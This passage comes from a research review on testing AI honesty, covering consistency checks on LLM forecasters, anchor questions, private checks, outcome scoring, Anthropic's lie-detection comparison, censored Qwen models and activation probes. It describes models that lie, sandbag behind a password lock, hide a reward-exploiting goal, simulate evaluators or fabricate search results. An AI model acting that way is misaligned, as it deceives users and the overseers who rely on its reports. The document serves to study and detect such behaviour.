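The researchers compared these scores with the Brier score, the mean squared forecast error. The table gives the correlation between the two across forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and other models of that time. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
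|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probability did well on both sets of questions, while the simplest checks were unreliable. There were at most 15 forecasters, so some of these results could be due to luck. But Andrews and Sarkar later found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models that forecast stock returns. So among ordinary models, consistency is a useful sign of accuracy even before outcomes are known.

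Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both things. Their own comparison supports this. A model's error rate on a college-level exam had a correlation of 0.55 with its forecasting error on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the combined consistency score. (A second measure of consistency, based on statistical tests, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

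Two things that are correlated because they share a cause can stop being correlated when someone changes one of them directly. Fit people tend to have a low resting heart rate, so heart rate helps to predict who will win a race, but a drug that slows the heart doesn't make anyone run faster. Similarly, general ability makes ordinary models both consistent and accurate, but developers who select or train a model to pass consistency checks may get the consistency without the ability. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, and its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. The researchers excluded forecasters that scored worse than this, so their correlations describe models that were at least producing real forecasts.

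### Does correcting a forecaster make it more accurate?

The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by making its answers consistent. For each question, their program generated a related one, worked out the trader's consistent prices, and used the price for the original question as the new answer. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of correction. Lower is better in every column.

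| Rule used for the correction | Violation of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.030 → 0.031 | 0.185 → 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

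Each correction worked on its own rule. Accuracy improved in two cases and got worse in the other two, so the researchers concluded that there was no reliable gain.

This is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a more accurate coherent alternative, because the theorem is about the total error over a set of questions, not the error on each one. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that later happens and 0.6 to its opposite. The correction changes these to 0.62 and 0.38. The total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.14. If a model answers the original questions more accurately than their negations, correcting one against the other will tend to make its answers to the original questions worse.

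Later experiments are just as mixed. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) forced a model's probabilities to obey the rules without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. According to the paper, larger models can look more coherent partly because they have become more confident in degenerate answers, and its measure can't separate this effect from real improvement. Yuan and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.1's forecasts to remove every measured violation, which reduced the Brier score by 2.8%. Their trained model achieved a 9.3% improvement, but only 2.7% when it couldn't read the reasoning behind each forecast. Most of its gain therefore came from the forecaster's evidence rather than from the rules alone.

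### Anchor questions

An anchor question has a known answer and is logically tied to questions whose answers are unknown. Including one in a consistency check lets the check test answers partly against known facts.

In the pumping-station example, four of the eight consistent answer sheets list the tank as full. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the pump runs while the tank is full, and the examiner can hear that it is silent.

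| What the examiner knows | Consistent sheets left | Sheets that list the tank as full |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 |
| The door is locked | 4 | 2 |
| The alarm is silent | 6 | 2 |
| The alarm is silent and the pump is running | 2 | 0 |

Knowing about the door rules out half the sheets but gives no evidence about the tank, because the two are unrelated. The silent alarm and the running pump together rule out every sheet that lists the tank as full, although nobody has looked inside. A good anchor therefore has to give evidence about the latent fact, because even a thousand anchors about the door would show only that the model is right about doors.

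In this example, the examiner could have worked out the answer without the model. Anchors are more useful when the model supplies information the examiner needs to connect them to the answer. An examiner may know how much electricity the pump used but not how much water it moves per unit of electricity. If the model gives that figure, the examiner can calculate how much water was pumped and compare the result with what the model says about the tank.

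Anchors can expose a consistent false position if it conflicts with a known answer, and they can also expose copies that have settled on a shared answer. In the majority-vote experiments on mathematics, known answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when training should stop. Anchors are weaker against an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is known to have the answer, the idealised evaluator that the model simulates uses it too, so the model gets the anchor right and is wrong only on questions without anchors.

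Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed training models in simulated worlds, where developers know every fact and can check every answer. They hoped the honesty would carry over to the real world. The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build simulations that were varied and realistic enough. If developers also trained on real data, a reporter might be honest only in the simulation.

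### Facts the evaluator knows privately

Evaluators can ask about a fact that the model has no indication they know. This tests an evaluation simulator where an ordinary anchor can't, because the simulator answers from the evidence it predicts the evaluators have.

In the software example, suppose the evaluator has privately learned that the tests never ran the faulty code and has confirmed the fault. The honest reporter still gives the fault a 95% probability. A simulator that thinks the evaluator has seen only the clean test results gives 5%.

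The result changes if the model suspects a private check. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluator shares its evidence, its best guess at the evaluator's opinion is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%. At even odds, the guess is 50%. The honest reporter answers 95% in both cases, because what the evaluator knows doesn't affect whether the code has a fault. An examiner could therefore keep the evidence fixed and vary only the description of the evaluator, as Evaluation-Conditioned Training did, to see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the model's answers depend on who is judging them, but if the answer stays the same, the model may be honest or may not have believed the descriptions.

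Private checks also let an evaluator estimate how often a model's answers are false. If 1% of its answers to some type of question were false, the chance of finding no false answer in 300 private checks drawn at random would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record over 300 checks is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The estimate covers only questions like those in the sample, and the sample can't include questions whose answers nobody can discover.

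Contest entrants suggested doing something similar in training by hiding random parts of the input from the reporter. A person labelling a case might then have seen a clue missing from the reporter's input, such as footage from a second camera, which the entrants hoped would make simulating the person much harder. The Alignment Research Center replied that a modified simulator could allow for its uncertainty. Because people label only the cases they are confident about, the simulator can infer what a confident person probably saw and give the answer that person would give. This takes extra work, but an honest reporter also has to make inferences about the missing input. If simulating a person was much easier than honest reporting before the masking, it could still be easier afterwards.

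The objection is about which model training would produce, so it doesn't count against using private checks to test a finished model, as long as the checks stay private.

### Outcomes that settle the answer later

A later outcome can provide evidence that nobody has when the model answers. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position, which let people check the inference.

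Scoring forecasts against actual outcomes reverses the incentive in the software example. The evaluator expected the simulator's 4.9% outage forecast to have a much smaller squared error than the honest forecast of 57.1%. If the honest forecast is correct, its expected squared error is 0.245 and the simulator's is 0.517. A single release is weak evidence, because there is a 43% chance of no outage, in which case the simulator's forecast would score better. Over ten similar releases, the honest forecast implies about six outages, while the simulator's implies fewer than one.

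This works because an outage depends on the fault. The outcome has to reveal the latent fact itself, which in the vault example could mean opening the vault and testing the diamond. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding a reporter for helping people predict the next hour of video instead, and found that a human simulator would do especially well. The simulator already has the predictor's forecast of the video, so it can tell people whatever story best fits what they are about to see. If the thief has rigged the camera, the video will keep showing a safe diamond, and the story that nothing happened will predict it perfectly.

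Outcomes can also help with questions that never resolve. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on the outcomes of the original questions and on consistency rules linking those questions to generated ones, most of which had no recorded outcome. The rules spread information from the known outcomes to the generated questions. The researchers measured accuracy only on the original questions, so we don't know how much the model's answers to the generated ones improved.

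The main limitation is that outcomes take time. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to test whether consistency also predicts accuracy over several years. Many questions, such as whether a company's accounts hide a fraud, may never be resolved. The impossibility theorem showed that correct feedback on other questions doesn't guarantee honesty on these.

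### Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques

If no outcome is available, developers can try to get the model to report what it already believes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared ways of doing this at the AI company Anthropic. They called a statement a lie if the model that made it believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They tested five cases:

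| Setting | What the model misreports | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Multiple-choice answers, when the user seems to want to do harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Solutions to maths problems | It solves them when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret instruction | Whether it has received an instruction in a simple cipher | It follows such instructions |
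| Hidden goal | Whether it tries to exploit flaws in reward models | It reveals this in some unusual kinds of prompt |
| MASK | Facts it is under pressure to misstate | It answers correctly without the pressure |

The first and last settings used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as released. The researchers trained the models in the other three to lie or to hide what they knew. They didn't allow any technique to use correct answers from the five settings, since developers wouldn't have those answers when it mattered.

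The best technique was further training on honest answers to unrelated questions. In one example, instructions tell the model to act as a car mechanic who plays down serious faults. When a user asks whether it has deceptive instructions, the model learns to say that it does. This training raised the average share of honest answers across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated computer code or ordinary web text helped much less, so the improvement didn't come only from the models forgetting how to lie.

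The combined method reached about 80% or more in three settings. The hidden goal was the hardest to bring out. Honesty training alone got honest answers to 36% of the questions about it, compared with 10% for prompting alone. An auditor could also ask several times, since four attempts with an honesty prompt were about as likely to produce at least one honest answer as one attempt with the best method.

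To detect lies, the researchers showed each model a transcript of its own answer in a new conversation and asked whether it contained anything false. This method scored 0.82 at ranking lies as more suspicious than honest answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the honesty-trained version of the model as the judge raised the score to 0.88.

How useful a lie detector is depends on how common lies are. Most of the detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's answers to everyday requests, though some of those answers did contain errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 answers in 1,000 are lies and a detector catches eight. At the 5% rate, it would also flag about 50 of the other answers, so only one flagged answer in seven would be a lie. That could be enough to help a human reviewer choose which answers to check, but not to show that a model lied.

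Confessions have the same problem. When the researchers had the password-locked model write the user's next message, the imagined user pointed out a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions but also after 40% of the correct ones. Such a message is therefore only about twice as likely after a wrong solution as after a correct one.

### Would these results hold for a model that passes consistency checks?

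Asking a model to judge its own answer in a new conversation is a kind of consistency check. A score of 0.82 means the models often called a statement false after making it themselves, so they weren't holding consistent false positions, even where researchers had trained them to lie.

Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that a lie kept up across many situations may not arise easily. The result is encouraging, but they acknowledge that they put little effort into making models that defend their lies. Their methods worked on models that contradict themselves, which are an easier case than models that lie consistently.

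Models trained to lie may also be poor stand-ins for models that came to lie without anyone intending it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that training can implant a lie in a narrow part of a model's behaviour, which makes it easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the detection technique. Unprompted lies may look quite different. The paper mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results, knowing that the user couldn't check it.

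The researchers tested two Chinese models from the Qwen3 family with 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, which suggested they knew the facts.

Several techniques made the answers more truthful. One dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a text in the voice of an unbiased AI. Another showed it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Training on general honesty data also worked, as it had at Anthropic. The strongest techniques also helped much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, though none removed all the false answers. When the Qwen3 models judged their own answers, they detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model.

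These models are closer to the approval-seeking case, because their developers rewarded them for giving the official version. But the falsehoods were still deliberate, since those developers set out to suppress particular facts. The test also has the same gap as Anthropic's, because the evidence that the models have learned the truth is that they sometimes state it. Nobody has run such a comparison on a model that gives the same false answer every time.

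### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations could in principle show what it believes even if its answers never do. Contrast-Consistent Search failed to identify these beliefs because several features fit its rules equally well. Probes trained on labelled statements avoid that problem if what they learn generalizes to new situations.

Results so far vary widely. An earlier study trained a probe on simple instructed lies and tested it on lies Llama 3.3 70B told during role-play, where it scored 0.96 on the same scale. When Wang and colleagues repeated this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the closest equivalent scored 0.70 and their best version 0.82. Probes did poorly on the model with a hidden goal, and the researchers stopped pursuing them. They had more success with a more specific tool, a feature inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents the correct option in a multiple-choice question.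 It detected every lie in the harm-pressure setting. Casademunt and colleagues had more success with general probes, which were about as accurate as asking the model to judge itself and took less compute.

Another idea from the 2022 contest was to change the predictor's internal state and see how the reporter's answers change. If a small change switches the reporter's answer to "the diamond is gone", its answers about the pedestal and the thief should change to match. This could show whether the answers depend on the variables the predictor uses. The Alignment Research Center gave the idea a prize, but thought it relied on each fact having a fixed place inside the predictor. A predictor that keeps a running list of claims might store the same fact in a different place each time.

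Internal evidence is therefore most useful alongside the other kinds. If a probe marks an answer as a likely lie, developers can follow up on that answer with a private check or an expensive inspection. The probe can't correct a sincere mistake, because a model that wrongly believes the tank is full has no hidden knowledge to find.

### How each kind of evidence bears on the three routes

| Added evidence | Idealised evaluator | Consistent false position | Focal answer |
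|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor questions | Weak, because the simulator uses the known answer too | Exposes any position that conflicts with the known answer | Exposes a shared answer that conflicts with the known one |
| Facts the evaluator knows privately | Strong for facts that someone can discover, while the check stays private | Exposes false answers to the questions checked, sincere or deliberate | Shows that the shared answer is wrong, but not why the copies agreed |
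| Later outcomes | Strong if the outcome depends on the latent fact and not just on appearances | Exposes sincere and deliberate falsehoods, but often late | Shows which shared answers were false |
| Internal evidence | Could separate the model's belief from the evaluator's, but a probe may find the wrong one | May reveal a deliberate falsehood, but not a sincere mistake | Could separate a shared error from a shared prediction, though this is untested |
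| Training for honesty | Uncertain, because developers can reward only the honesty they can recognise | Reduced lies in models that contradict themselves, and untested on those that don't | May lead copies to report their own beliefs, but leaves shared errors in place |
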